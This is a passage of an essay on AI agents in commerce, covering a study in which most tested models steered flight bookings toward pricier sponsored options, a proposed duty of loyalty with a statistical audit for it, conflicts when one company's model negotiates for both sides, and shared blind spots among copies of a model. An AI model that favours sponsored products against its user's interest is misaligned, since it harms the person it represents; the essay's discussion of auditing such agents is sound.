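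Agents can also work against their users. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models helped people book flights. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. An agent like this acts as another salesman, and it is more dangerous if the user has told it the most she can pay.

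The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies entrusted with people's personal data should owe them a duty of loyalty. That duty would also suit an AI agent that represents a user. Inspectors could test an agent's loyalty by giving it two equally good flights and randomly choosing which one is sponsored. A loyal agent would pick the sponsored flight half the time. Detecting one that picks it 60% of the time would take about 200 test bookings, which software could easily handle. Funding loyal agents is harder, because if sellers can't subsidise them, users will have to pay, and some novices will do without.

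Loyalty becomes harder still when the same AI company supplies both sides. Its model might negotiate for both the supermarket and the jam maker, with the supermarket's limit of $110 in one conversation and the jam maker's limit of $90 in the other. The company can't favour either side on price without hurting the other, so it would at least have to keep the two conversations strictly separate.

Copies of a model may share blind spots as well. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate and then answer again. Panels that mixed models from different companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that decline may be due to chance. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, a customer who wants a second opinion on a chatbot's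 advice would be wise to get it from another company's model.

Finally, people who rely on an agent may stop learning about the market. A jam maker whose agent handles every sale may never find out what other shops pay, so she won't notice if it starts getting bad prices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people retained knowledge from AI recommendations only if they actively considered them. An agent could show its owner the offers it rejected and ask her to choose among the best few, which would also give her a chance to catch a fake one. But many people want an agent so that they don't have to think about radiators or jam prices, and they may approve whatever comes first on the list.
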